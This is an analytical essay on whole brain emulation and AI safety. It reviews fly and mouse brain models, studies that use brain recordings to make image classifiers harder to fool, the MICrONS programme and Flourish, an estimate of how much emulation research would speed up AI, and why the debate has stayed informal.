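Models of the fruit fly, which has about 130,000 neurons in its brain and another 15,000 in its nerve cord, have done surprisingly well. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole brain with one of the simplest model neurons in use, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. They took the connections from the map and did not train the network to behave like a fly, but it still reproduced the circuits for feeding and grooming. They compared the model with living flies on which neurons respond to a taste or a touch and which ones set off the movement.

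This is good evidence that a wiring map plus a crude rule for neurons can explain a lot, but it comes from circuits that are easy for the method. Feeding and grooming are brief, well-studied responses that require little memory from the fly.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's visual system by fixing the connections according to the connectome and training the unknown properties of the cells until the network could detect motion. Individual model cells agreed with recordings from real ones, and this was a real prediction because the network had been trained on the task and not on the recordings. Someone worried about copies with learned parts should find this fairly reassuring, at least for a circuit whose job is known, but nobody could write down the equivalent task for a person's conscience.

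Benjamin Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the behaviour of courting male flies. They silenced one type of visual neuron at a time in the flies, and trained the network to reproduce the altered courtship when they switched off its matching part. This ties parts of the model to parts of the animal more firmly than training on normal behaviour would. But training determined most of the network's inner workings, so it copies the fly's brain less closely than Shiu's model does.

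Mineault and colleagues point out that an average connectome may be enough in animals that are built much alike. That helps in modelling flies but makes the result harder to extend to people. The fly models mostly use wiring that flies share to predict behaviour they share, while the safety argument for emulation depends on the wiring that makes one person more trustworthy than another.

### Predicting what a mouse's neurons will do

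Models of mouse visual cortex work differently. The usual design, called a "digital twin", is a neural network that takes in what the mouse sees, its eye position and its pupil size, and predicts how strongly each recorded neuron will respond. A shared core processes the visual input, and a small readout for each neuron combines the core's outputs to predict that neuron's response. Training sets nearly all of the network's parameters, and its connections need not match any in the mouse's brain.

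Eric Wang and colleagues, who released their model as a preprint in 2023 and published it in 2025, trained a core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice watching films. When they added a new mouse, 16 minutes of recording gave predictions as good as 76 minutes would have given without the other eight. They tested the predictions against recorded responses to films that the model had not seen. (The model belongs to MICrONS, a programme that the American government funded partly in the hope of better AI.)

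Mineault and colleagues combined ten studies of this kind to estimate how accuracy grows with recording time *t*:

share explained = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, *a* and *c* are constants fitted to the data, and the share leaves out random variation that no model could predict. They estimate that reaching 80% would take about 3 hours of recording for the first visual area in macaque monkeys, 8 hours for the same area in mice, and 26 hours for a later visual area in macaques.

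In their simulations, recording more data from each neuron did not make up for a wrong core, which multiplied the whole accuracy curve by a number below one. If the core captures only 60% of what the cells compute, for example, accuracy levels off at 60% even with unlimited data on each neuron. They also describe these models as static snapshots combined from several animals, and expect that personalised models and models that can learn will need more data.

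Other teams build their models from biological data. One group simulated part of the mouse's visual cortex as a network of 230,000 neurons, with about 50,000 of them modelled in detail. A second version made entirely of simple neurons gave consistent results, so the detail evidently mattered little for the activity they measured. Simulating one second of activity in a network of 30,000 to 50,000 detailed neurons takes about 500 processor-hours, so simulating an hour would take about 1.8 million. This is one reason nobody has run such a model long enough to see whether it stays stable.

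Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained an artificial network to make a simulated rat's body imitate the movements of real rats, without copying any of a rat brain's wiring. Activity in the network still came to resemble activity in the brain areas that control movement in real rats. If a network can resemble a brain this way without being a copy of one, then similar recorded activity is weak evidence that an attempt to copy a brain has succeeded.

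### A short match and a long life

The tests on these animals measure whether the right neurons respond or the body moves the right way. A person's values show up when they have to choose between things they want, often over months and with nobody watching. A model could predict every neuron's response to a film and still have the wrong rules for plasticity.

Slow errors are especially easy to miss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a faulty rule moves some quantity away from its proper value by 0.01% of that value every second. In a ten-second test the error would reach 0.1%, too small to detect in the noise of any recording. After three hours it would be larger than the proper value itself. A biological brain has processes that pull such quantities back into range, but static models leave those processes out.

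Even a very good copy soon diverges from the original, which complicates longer tests. Mineault and colleagues compare this to weather and climate. Forecasters can't predict rain on a given afternoon next year, but they can predict what kind of summer a place usually has. The researchers suggest an "embodied Turing test" for emulated animals, in which a judge watches a virtual beaver, for example, and decides whether it behaves like a real one. They would test it in several environments, including unfamiliar ones, and check whether it learns, forgets and gets confused as a real beaver would.

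Having a judge assess whether an emulation's behaviour is typical of its species would be a much better test than matching reflexes. But it would be insufficient for human emulations, because a person who had become slightly more ruthless since the scan would still pass.

### Teaching image classifiers with brain recordings

An "adversarial example" is an input that someone has altered slightly to make an AI misread it. In an example from Mineault and colleagues, a change too small to see makes a program label a chihuahua as a microwave with high confidence. Similar attacks work on language models and on programs that play Go better than any human. People don't seem to be fooled by changes this small, so researchers wondered whether a network that represented images more like a brain does would also resist them.

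Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed 5,100 grey photographs to mice on a treadmill, for half a second each, while recording thousands of neurons in visual cortex. For every pair of photographs they calculated how similar the neural responses were. Then they trained an image classifier with two aims at once:

total error = classification error + α × mismatch with the mouse's similarities

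The constant α sets how strongly the mouse data influence training. Training penalises the network for treating two pictures as very different when the mouse's cortex responds to them similarly.

On images with the most random noise, the classifier was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for an ordinary classifier. Similarities calculated from a model of the mouse's neurons produced this improvement, but those calculated from the raw recordings did not. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to real neurons responding differently each time an animal sees the same picture.

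The results for deliberate attacks were much less impressive. The table gives the smallest change to the pixels that fooled each classifier on a typical image, first on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then in the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary digital picture.

| Training | Change needed | In brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 | 0.6 |
| With scrambled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.8 |
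| With real mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.9 |
| On adversarial examples (an earlier network) | 0.029 | 7.4 |

The mouse data made attacks about a third harder, but scrambled data gave more than half of that improvement. Even the best mouse-trained classifier failed when an attacker changed the pixels by less than one brightness step. Adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers, worked more than eight times as well. Li and colleagues fairly reply that this method takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the type of attack used in training.

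In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), Safarani, Nix and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures and, at the same time, to predict the responses of 458 neurons in the first visual area of two macaques. They then tested it on 14 common kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, that it hadn't seen in training. The monkey data helped with nine of them, but not with the group of weather effects, such as fog and snow. Scrambled data gave no benefit, which is a cleaner result than the earlier one from mice.

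Joel Dapello and colleagues reported the largest gains, which Mineault and colleagues include in their review. In one experiment, Dapello's group put a fixed model of the monkey's first visual area in front of a standard classifier, which raised its accuracy under strong attack by 37 percentage points. In another, they trained a network to match 188 neurons from a later visual area. Accuracy under attack rose by 21 points on pictures like those the monkeys had seen, and by about 11 on a different collection of photographs. But the attacks in the second experiment changed each pixel by only a quarter to half of a brightness step. Defences that work against such small attacks may do little against those in current tests, which allow changes of four steps.

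### Brains against the best ordinary defence

Most of these studies compared a brain-trained network with an unprotected one. Mineault and colleagues think the comparison with adversarial training matters more for safety, and they ran simulations to make that comparison. They used a network they had already made robust in place of the brain. They then trained a second network to copy its answers, and sometimes its internal activity, and attacked the second network.

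With the smallest training set, the second network was 45% accurate under attack when it copied only the answers, and 62% when it also copied the activity. Adversarial training alone reached 68%, and combining it with copying the activity added at most one more point. By the paper's estimate, gaining that point by ordinary means could take about twice as much computing. In a further test on small photographs, adding noise to the copied activity reduced the advantage and eventually eliminated it. This fits the result with the raw data from mice, since real recordings are noisy.

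An experiment on a monkey gives a more basic reason for doubt. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, asked whether neurons near the end of the monkey's visual pathway resist attack. They built a model of 21 recording sites in the brain. Over six days, they repeatedly used the model to design altered pictures, showed these to the monkey, and improved the model with the results.

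The sites were about ten times less sensitive to small changes than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. After a small alteration, a picture of something a site did not normally respond to could make it fire about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for the kind of picture it normally responded to most. The true sensitivity can only be higher, because the alterations were designed using an imperfect model of the monkey's neural responses.

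Guo and colleagues measured single sites, but a monkey recognises a dog using a great many neurons together, so their result doesn't show that the monkey was fooled. If the brain's robustness comes from how it combines the neurons' signals, copying the neurons one by one could miss that robustness. A whole brain emulation would also copy how the signals are combined, so the result counts against brain-trained classifiers more than against emulation.

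### What researchers have tried since

Much of the later work refines biologically based front ends for networks, and the basic effect has held up across several designs. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports that a front end shaped like the first visual area helps only if its units also respond as real neurons do. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds the stages between the eye and the cortex. *Beyond topography* (2025) reports gains from arranging a network's units as the cortex arranges its neurons, with similar ones close together.

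The best recent evidence comes from human brain scans. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks from an earlier experiment, each trained to match activity in one of seven visual regions. The later the region in the brain's visual pathway, the better the network resisted adversarial attacks. Networks trained on random signals, or on scans matched to the wrong pictures, didn't show this benefit. Each scan measurement averages over tens of thousands of neurons, so the benefit didn't depend on fine detail. But the comparisons were still with unprotected networks and networks trained on scrambled data, not with adversarially trained networks.

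Shao and colleagues investigated why training on brain scans made networks harder to fool. The more robust networks relied more on a middle band of visual detail, neither very coarse nor very fine, which people also need for recognising objects. The correlation between robustness and reliance on this band was 0.98. Yet when they trained new networks to rely on that band, the networks became easier to fool. Training networks to rely on coarse detail helped a little, but much less than the brain scans had, even though it caused a far larger change in which detail the networks relied on.

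Researchers found a feature that accompanied the benefit in every network, but copying that feature alone made things worse. This should worry anyone who hopes to take only the safe parts of a brain, because whatever makes a person kind will presumably be harder to isolate than a well-understood property of vision.

Other studies test whether robustness and similarity to a brain are correlated. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds only a weak correlation on average across a large collection of vision models, though some measures of human-likeness predict robustness well. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) finds that nine adversarially trained networks are no more similar to two macaque visual areas than ordinary networks are.

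In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust image classifiers categorize pictures as people do. They took four of the most robust classifiers and made 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed, so that one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier predicted a person's choice 49–51% of the time on pictures designed to divide it from another classifier, whereas the majority view of other people predicted it 85–87% of the time.

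The first figure had to average about 50% across the four classifiers, because the two classifiers paired on each picture give opposite answers and exactly one of them agrees with the person. It does show that none of the four was clearly more humanlike than the others. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

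Emulation projects could borrow the method. Suppose two versions of an emulated mouse predict recordings from the living mouse equally well. A team could search for situations in which the two versions would act differently, then put the living mouse in them. At least one version would be wrong each time. This would find hidden errors far faster than testing both on more of the same films, but only errors that the two versions don't share.

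### From vision to moral judgement

Resisting doctored photographs is a rather small part of being safe. In the experiment that bears most directly on values, Mineault and colleagues report, a team trained large language models further on brain scans of people making moral decisions and got no improvement. The team may have had too little data, so this is weak evidence that the approach can't work. It is also the only result of its kind that Mineault and colleagues describe.

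Brain recordings have done more to improve the ordinary abilities of AI models. Speech models trained further on brain scans of people listening to stories got better at recognising speech and at other tasks that depend on meaning. These improvements make an AI more capable, but not obviously safer.

Asking people also costs less than scanning them. When volunteers clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it, a network trained on their clicks became more resistant to some attacks, without any brain data. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, while the best results that Mineault and colleagues list are about 7 for decoding text from brain scans and about 13 for decoding speech from electrodes inside the brain. A recording is therefore worth making mainly when it contains something that people can't or won't say, such as whether they mean to keep a promise.

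Mineault and colleagues suggest recording the brain activity of a few people for tens of hours while they play games that involve cooperation and deceit, such as *Diplomacy*, in which players make alliances and often betray them. As of 2024, they knew of no attempt to train an AI on brain recordings from people playing games. A fairly direct test would be to train one copy of an AI on the real recordings and another on scrambled ones, have both play against strangers, and count how many agreements each breaks.

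## Whether brain research has sped up AI so far

People who fear spillover expect AI developers to benefit from emulation research long before anyone emulates a person. AI researchers have borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour since the 1940s, so there is a long record to check. The relevant questions are how often a finding about the brain led to better AI and how much detail about the brain researchers needed to use it.

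### What two famous methods took from biology

Convolutional networks, which made computers good at recognising pictures, are the best example of brain research influencing AI. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found that some cells responded to an edge at one place and angle, and others to the same edge anywhere within a small area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. At the end of the 1980s, Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a network with a similar layout to read handwritten digits.

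LeCun's convolutional network kept little from the research on cats' vision. In a convolutional network, all the units in a group detect the same small pattern, each in its own part of the picture, so they share one set of weights. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with one unit per pixel and each unit covering a patch of 5 by 5, a group would have 250,000 weights to learn without sharing, but has only 25 with it. No known mechanism in the brain keeps thousands of distant synapses at identical strengths. LeCun's network also learned by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts them all, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains learn this way.

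Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, owes even less to the inside of the brain. Richard Sutton developed one of its central methods, temporal-difference learning, from psychologists' models of how animals come to expect rewards and from dynamic programming, a mathematical technique for planning many steps ahead. A backgammon program that uses the method estimates its chance of winning before and after each turn, and calculates

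error = new estimate − old estimate

If the program estimates a 60% chance of winning and a turn later estimates 45%, the error is −15 percentage points, and it slightly lowers its rating of the earlier position. This lets it learn from every turn without waiting to see who wins.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM used this method in TD-Gammon, which became a very strong backgammon player through thousands of games against itself. In a blog post, Balcombe treats its success as proof that Sutton's "biological intuition" was a blueprint for machine intelligence. But Sutton had drawn on theories of animal behaviour, and most of the biology came later. Nearly a decade after his work, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal much the same kind of error.

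### How much credit the brain deserves

This sequence fits Gershman's conclusion in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) that AI researchers were "loosely inspired by the brain", while ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the online neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, goes further, arguing that much of what has driven AI's recent success has moved away from the brain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has no internal dynamics and can't tell time. By contrast, John von Neumann's 1945 design for the digital computer cited only one paper, a founding work of computational neuroscience. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks.

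Others give neuroscience more credit. The National Academies' workshop report *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) traces the architecture of machine learning back to the brain in many ways, starting with the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 198 Tony Zador*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador argues that AI can still learn from biology, especially from evolution and brain development. The Transmitter essay *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* includes data and energy efficiency among the lessons still to learn.

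The two camps disagree less about the facts than about how much credit neuroscience deserves for loosely inspiring AI, and several of the optimists are mainly talking about the future. Spillover depends on whether AI would have arrived later without the neuroscience. Engineers were already sliding small filters over images for other purposes, so they might well have invented convolutional networks without the experiments on cats, perhaps some years later.

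AI researchers who borrowed ideas from neuroscience needed very little detail. Fukushima based his neural network on a rough description of two kinds of cell, without a map of any circuit. Supporters of emulation research can point out that detailed brain data has no record of improving AI. Opponents can answer that if a rough description was enough, an unfinished emulation project might reveal something important for AI quite early.

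### A hundred million dollars to learn from a mouse

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is the closest thing to a test of whether detailed brain data speeds up AI. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, announced it in January 2015. According to Nextgov's *How Reverse-Engineering the Brain Could Help Machines Learn* (2015), IARPA wanted "a quantum leap in machine learning", including a human-like ability to recognise something after a single example (one-shot learning).

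The U.S. government committed $100 million to three teams, each with a five-year plan, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. The teams would record neurons in a living rodent's cortex while the animal looked at things, then map the connections between neurons in the same cubic millimetre. The programme's manager, Jacob Vogelstein, said this should help AI because engineers guess at the millions of small choices involved in turning a theory of perception into working code. If researchers could read the right settings off the brain, he argued, they would have far fewer designs to try.

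The mathematician David Mumford, who had supervised one of the team leaders but had no part in MICrONS, thought the recordings would be real progress. He was more sceptical about transferring the results to artificial networks, an idea he called "a little more far out".

The mapping went well. In April 2025, the teams published ten papers on a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing 523 million connections, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. They had recorded the activity of 76,000 cells while the mouse watched video clips. The BRAIN Initiative counts 200,000 cells in the map, while Nature Asia's summary (2025) gives about 84,000 neurons. The larger figure presumably includes other kinds of cell.

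The results for AI were much smaller. IARPA's summary sheet *MICrONS* (2022) says that in mid-2019 the programme first showed that an algorithm informed by the brain could "outperform the state of the art", and that the final algorithms coped better with noise in difficult visual scenes. It describes human-like performance as still to come and reports no success at one-shot learning.

IARPA doesn't name the 2019 algorithm, but the mouse-trained image classifier by Li and colleagues fits the description. It was published that year by a team from Baylor College of Medicine, one of the main contractors, and handled noisy pictures far better than an ordinary classifier. If this was the algorithm, calling it "state of the art" is generous. Li and colleagues used small grey pictures and a standard network, and their method roughly doubled the training time. Some of the benefit had little to do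 with the mouse data, since the classifier also improved somewhat when they replaced those data with similarities from another artificial network.

A later experiment with monkeys raises the same doubt. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), classifiers trained with real and scrambled brain recordings differed in accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The real recordings did make the classifier harder to fool, but they came from only about a hundred neurons in each monkey, and the monkeys were under anaesthetic.

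MICrONS produced an AI method, but a minor one, and there is no sign that the large AI companies have adopted it. Ten years after the announcement, the BRAIN Initiative's director, John Ngai, wrote that the answer to whether AI can improve by learning how the brain learns was now "closer to 'yes'", but his example was still a forecast, that the work "will likely also inform AI models". Meanwhile, AI has become much better at learning from a few examples, mostly because companies trained larger networks on more data. It is easier to see how AI helped MICrONS. According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, deep learning traced the connections before people and other software corrected them.

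MICrONS is weaker evidence against spillover than it appears. Li and colleagues used recordings of neural activity, not the wiring map, so their method drew nothing from the most expensive part of the programme. AI researchers have had little time to use the full results, which came out several years after IARPA received its algorithms. On Byrnes's account, a map of adult cortex mostly shows what the mouse had learned, not how it learned.

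### Flourish

A new company, Flourish, is now trying something similar with more money. It has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. About a fifth came from Jeff Bezos and the rest from a group of investors that included Alphabet's venture fund GV. Five weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) had described talks at the same valuation, citing people familiar with them.

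Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who created the project that became Internet Explorer, founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. The company estimates that a data-centre graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, and it hopes to cut AI's energy use by more than a factor of ten. It plans a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a repeating unit of the cortex. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* says the company will use connectomics to design new AI architectures.

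Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. It wants consumer devices to run a model that learns continuously even sooner. Today's language models mostly stop learning when their training ends, so this would be an advance if it worked, and it is close to what opponents of emulation research fear. Flourish isn't trying to emulate anyone, so an AI developer could obtain the brain's learning methods even if every emulation project closed.

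The investment is evidence that some well-informed people expect the brain to be useful to AI, but not that they are right, since venture investors can make money overall even when most of their investments fail.

### Where the one-day estimate comes from

An appendix to the 2026 memo on the cost and value of emulation tries to put a number on spillover. It concerns a $100 million grant for emulation research before AGI, which happens to be the price of MICrONS. The calculation multiplies two shares:

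acceleration = neuroscience's share of AI progress × the grant's share of relevant neuroscience

To estimate the first share, the memo classifies the main advances in deep learning by whether neuroscience was a direct cause, a loose connection or no influence. By a generous count, neuroscience accounts for about 20% of progress over the whole history, about 5% over the past fifteen years and almost nothing over the past five. Much recent progress has come from engineering that does not draw on the brain, such as better optimisers and better selection of training data.

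Spending gives another rough check. The memo estimates annual spending at $100–200 billion for AI research and $2–4 billion, about 2% as much, for neuroscience that deals with how brains compute. If neuroscience contributed far more than 2% of progress, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more of it. They may well neglect research that takes decades to produce results, but the memo's author doubts that this explains such a large gap. The author's mean estimate of neuroscience's share of progress is 3%, though the author thinks the most likely share is zero.

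| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Grant's share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| AI arrives earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The last row is the product multiplied by a year, and it doesn't depend on how far away AGI is. If AGI is twenty years away instead of ten, the grant is half as large a share of the neuroscience done by then, but neuroscience has twice as much AI progress to speed up.

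The memo is inconsistent about how much the world spends, using $2–4 billion a year to compare neuroscience with AI but $1–2 billion to work out the grant's share. Using the larger figure in both places lowers the central estimate of the speed-up to about a third of a day. Using the $0.5 billion given in the memo's main text raises it to about two days, which is still small. If Flourish spends its $500 million evenly over five years, that is equivalent to one such grant a year, and the central estimate implies a total speed-up to AI of about four days.

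The high estimate allows for a rare breakthrough. It assumes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience finds something fundamental that AI is missing, and that the discovery saves AI developers five years. That averages one year saved per decade, or 10%. Although the average effect of the $100 million grant is only a few days, the grant has about a one in 700 chance of paying for the discovery that brings AI forward by five years, using the central figure for the grant's share.

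A day's acceleration, which the memo's author considers negligible, is large enough to matter when compared with the benefit the memo claims for the grant, a reduction in existential risk of three in a million. Suppose that each extra year of preparation before AGI lowers that risk by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days then adds about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. The two are equal only if a year of preparation lowers the risk by about 0.14 of a percentage point, and many people who worry about AI would put the figure higher. Both numbers are tiny and rest on guesses, so this doesn't prove that the grant would do harm, but a donor can't ignore spillover just because it amounts to a day.

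### Whether a weak record is reassuring

The 2026 case against emulation research argues that brain research has done little to speed up AI because neuroscientists have found little for AI developers to copy. It compares judging neuroscience by its average past effect on AI to judging the danger of nuclear physics by its military uses before 1938.

This is largely right as a point about evidence. Someone who thinks brain research will never matter much to AI expects a weak record, and so does someone who thinks it will matter only once researchers understand the cortex. Suppose someone gives the two views equal odds, and thinks a record this weak was certain under the first and 90% likely under the second. The record should then lower their confidence in the second only from 50% to about 47%.

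The one-day estimate could be wrong for the same reason. It treats a dollar of emulation research as being as useful to AI as an average dollar of neuroscience. But a serious emulation project would spend much of its money studying the rules of plasticity, which might be what AI developers most want to know. If that work were ten times as useful to AI as the average, the central estimate would rise from 0.8 days to about eight days.

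The reply makes the fear hard to disprove, though, because any brain research that hasn't helped AI can be explained by saying that neuroscience hasn't got far enough. The argument's author does make one testable claim, that harm begins when researchers have solved as little as 5% of the problems. If so, methods useful to AI should start to appear well before anyone emulates a mouse. He also concedes that if the MICrONS data is already very good, this is some kind of argument that more wiring maps alone won't help AI much, although human cortex might contain ideas that mouse cortex doesn't.

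Two projects will provide better evidence. BRAIN CONNECTS, the American programme that grew out of MICrONS, aims to map a whole mouse brain, about 500 times as much tissue as MICrONS mapped, and will take many years. Flourish should have results by about 2031. The strongest evidence would be a continuous learning method that the company derived from measured synapses and that outperformed the best engineered method with the same amount of computing. But many forecasters now expect AI to match the best human researchers before 2031, and by then AI research may have much less to gain from studying the brain.

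## Why the arguments have stayed informal

Much of the debate over emulation and AI safety has taken place in informal writing. For example, the estimate that a $100 million grant would bring AGI forward by about a day comes from an appendix to a forum post, and a language model wrote most of that appendix. The arguments have stayed informal partly because nobody has an emulation to examine. Also, few people worked on the question, and those who did had other things to do and discussed a lot of it in private.

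### Talks, reports and forum posts

Salamon made the main early case for emulation in a talk, which survives as a short abstract and a transcript that her institute released three years later. Sandberg and Bostrom published the roadmap as a technical report of their own institute, and Bostrom published his analysis of the dangers in a book. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford institute by Sandberg (2024), lists three papers that its researchers wrote about emulation after the roadmap, one each on feasibility, ethics and safety, and a book by Hanson, who was an associate of the institute.

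Eckersley and Sandberg published their safety paper in a journal. In 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed eight works that cite it, or about two every three years. Crossref misses forum posts and some books, so the true number is higher. Still, very few academics appear to have replied to the paper, improved on it or tried to refute it.

Two more journal articles appeared in 2025, but neither is about whether anyone should speed up emulation for the sake of AI safety. Bradley and Saad's article is about the treatment of digital minds. They submitted it in August 2024, revised it the following April and had it accepted in May, so reviewers had time to object. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) discuss how to judge the quality of a copy and take it as an axiom that emulation will happen.

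The debate mostly takes place on forums. LessWrong's index of posts on emulation has more than 140 entries going back to 2010. Judging by the titles, fewer than a quarter are about AI risk, and the rest deal with topics such as personal identity, consciousness, worms and fiction. About fifteen people made most of the arguments on both sides, and several of them were colleagues.

Forum comments can be good, but nobody has a duty to write them. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* led to an exchange between Byrnes and its author that was probably more searching than many referees' reports. A 2010 post in favour of pursuing emulation drew 248 comments. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which takes about 41 minutes to read and contains the most detailed calculations published on the subject, drew two. In one, a reader agreed with the conclusion,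 advised the author to explain how AI had helped with the writing, and remarked that almost nobody was reading the post. In the other, the author thanked the reader. Neither comment mentioned that one of the post's computing estimates was ten times too low.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* acknowledges this problem. It warns that any influence it has will be at significant risk of being mistaken unless somebody pushes back. It also says that its section on missing human traits would be better if it cited real people whose brain abnormalities led them to behave harmfully towards others, and that its argument about difficulty might be stronger if it drew on past attempts to model a single living cell. Someone could do both now in a few months using published sources, so the lack of an emulation doesn't excuse all of the informality.

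### Strategy discussed in private

In March 2012, a reader of the Singularity Institute's workshop report asked why people discussed strategy for advanced AI so little in public. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, replied that almost none of the strategy work had been published. The staff had held a series of ten-hour strategy meetings that January alone. He expected Bostrom's forthcoming book to include much of what they and their Oxford colleagues had worked out.

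In a later exchange he said the backlog existed because there was too much to write up, other projects often seemed more valuable, and people hesitated to put their names to half-baked reasoning. At strategy meetings, the staff kept returning to arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more but nobody had written down. A critic answered that knowledge held by only a few people did little to build a research community, and might not even guide the institute well, since no outsider could check it.

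The critic was right about checking, because readers of the 2011 workshop's report can see the 14% estimate and the verdict against accelerating emulation, but not most of the reasoning behind them. They can't tell whether the participants considered and rejected a particular objection or never thought of it. Bostrom's book made many of the arguments public in 2014, but a lot of later writing drew on the same few pages of it, which is a poor substitute for several people working through the problem separately.

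Some people also fear that publishing could speed up AI. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes pointed out that the post's author had co-written a well-known paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Byrnes thought the paper clearly failed the author's own standard, because it might have helped AI developers a little. The author agreed that it probably shouldn't have been published. The author hopes social pressure will delay AGI, partly by making researchers who do conceptual work on AI "afraid to talk about it or share it".

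Silence is hard to keep up, though. Sandberg describes a problem that he, Bostrom and a colleague named the unilateralist's curse. If any one member of a group can release something on behalf of everyone, the group's caution depends on whichever member is most optimistic. Suppose that twenty researchers each know a dangerous finding, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is

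1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Their main remedy is for the group to decide together, so its members have to talk to one another. Private discussion is therefore a sensible way to handle a finding about how the cortex learns.

Fear of helping AI developers may explain why some technical ideas stayed private, but it makes less sense for most of the strategic arguments about emulation. Nobody could build a better AI from Salamon's calculation about lead times or Bostrom's point about two transitions. Muehlhauser's reasons, which amount to a shortage of time and confidence, are more convincing for the strategy work.

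### What a test would need

A well-staffed field would still have trouble testing these arguments, because researchers don't yet have even an emulated worm to experiment on. In 2011, davidad wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating a nematode worm was still an open problem in 2020. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reports that the problem was still open in 2025 for lack of data, and that he had abandoned his own worm project in 2012. His prediction was unusually useful because it could turn out wrong and had a date, which most claims about emulation and AI safety lack.

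Safety researchers who study language models are in a much better position because they can run the systems they argue about. They can put a model through the same situation thousands of times, change one detail, and count how often its behaviour changes.

Supporters of emulation argued in 2010 that a thousand uploaded people would restrain the few sociopaths among them. One could argue equally well that the few would corrupt the rest. A researcher could test the same question about a group of language models by instructing a few members to cheat, counting how many of the others join in, and repeating the run without the cheaters. For emulated people, each side can only cite how humans have behaved in other circumstances, and both can find plenty of examples.

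Donors usually need to know what a little more research would change, which is even harder to test. If a well-behaved emulation were running in 2050, that wouldn't show that someone who paid for brain scanning in 2026 had made the world safer. The emulation might have arrived at the same time anyway, or the scans might have helped an AI company more than they helped emulation. Economists sometimes estimate the effect of grants by comparing laboratories that narrowly won one with laboratories that narrowly missed out. But too few laboratories study brain emulation for this to work well, and the method would measure papers and patents rather than the risk of a catastrophe.

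Parts of the dispute could be tested sooner. Hilton (2022), in *Whole brain emulation*, suggests that emulations might be easier to understand than other AI because people have so much experience of understanding one another. The memo on the AI transition takes the opposite view because researchers can see so much of what happens inside a language model. Psychologists could ask people to predict what a close friend will do in an unfamiliar situation, ask AI researchers to predict what a language model will do in a comparable one, and compare the two groups' accuracy. A friend would be an imperfect stand-in for an emulation, but the results would be more informative than the current exchange of opinions.

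### No agreed standard for a good copy

A test also needs a pass mark, and nobody has agreed on one for emulations. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for mapping brains, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Some researchers think that data on how the brain functions would be enough, while others insist on accurate biophysics. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" as the least a model must include to count as an emulation, but add that a model can meet this definition and still be inaccurate.

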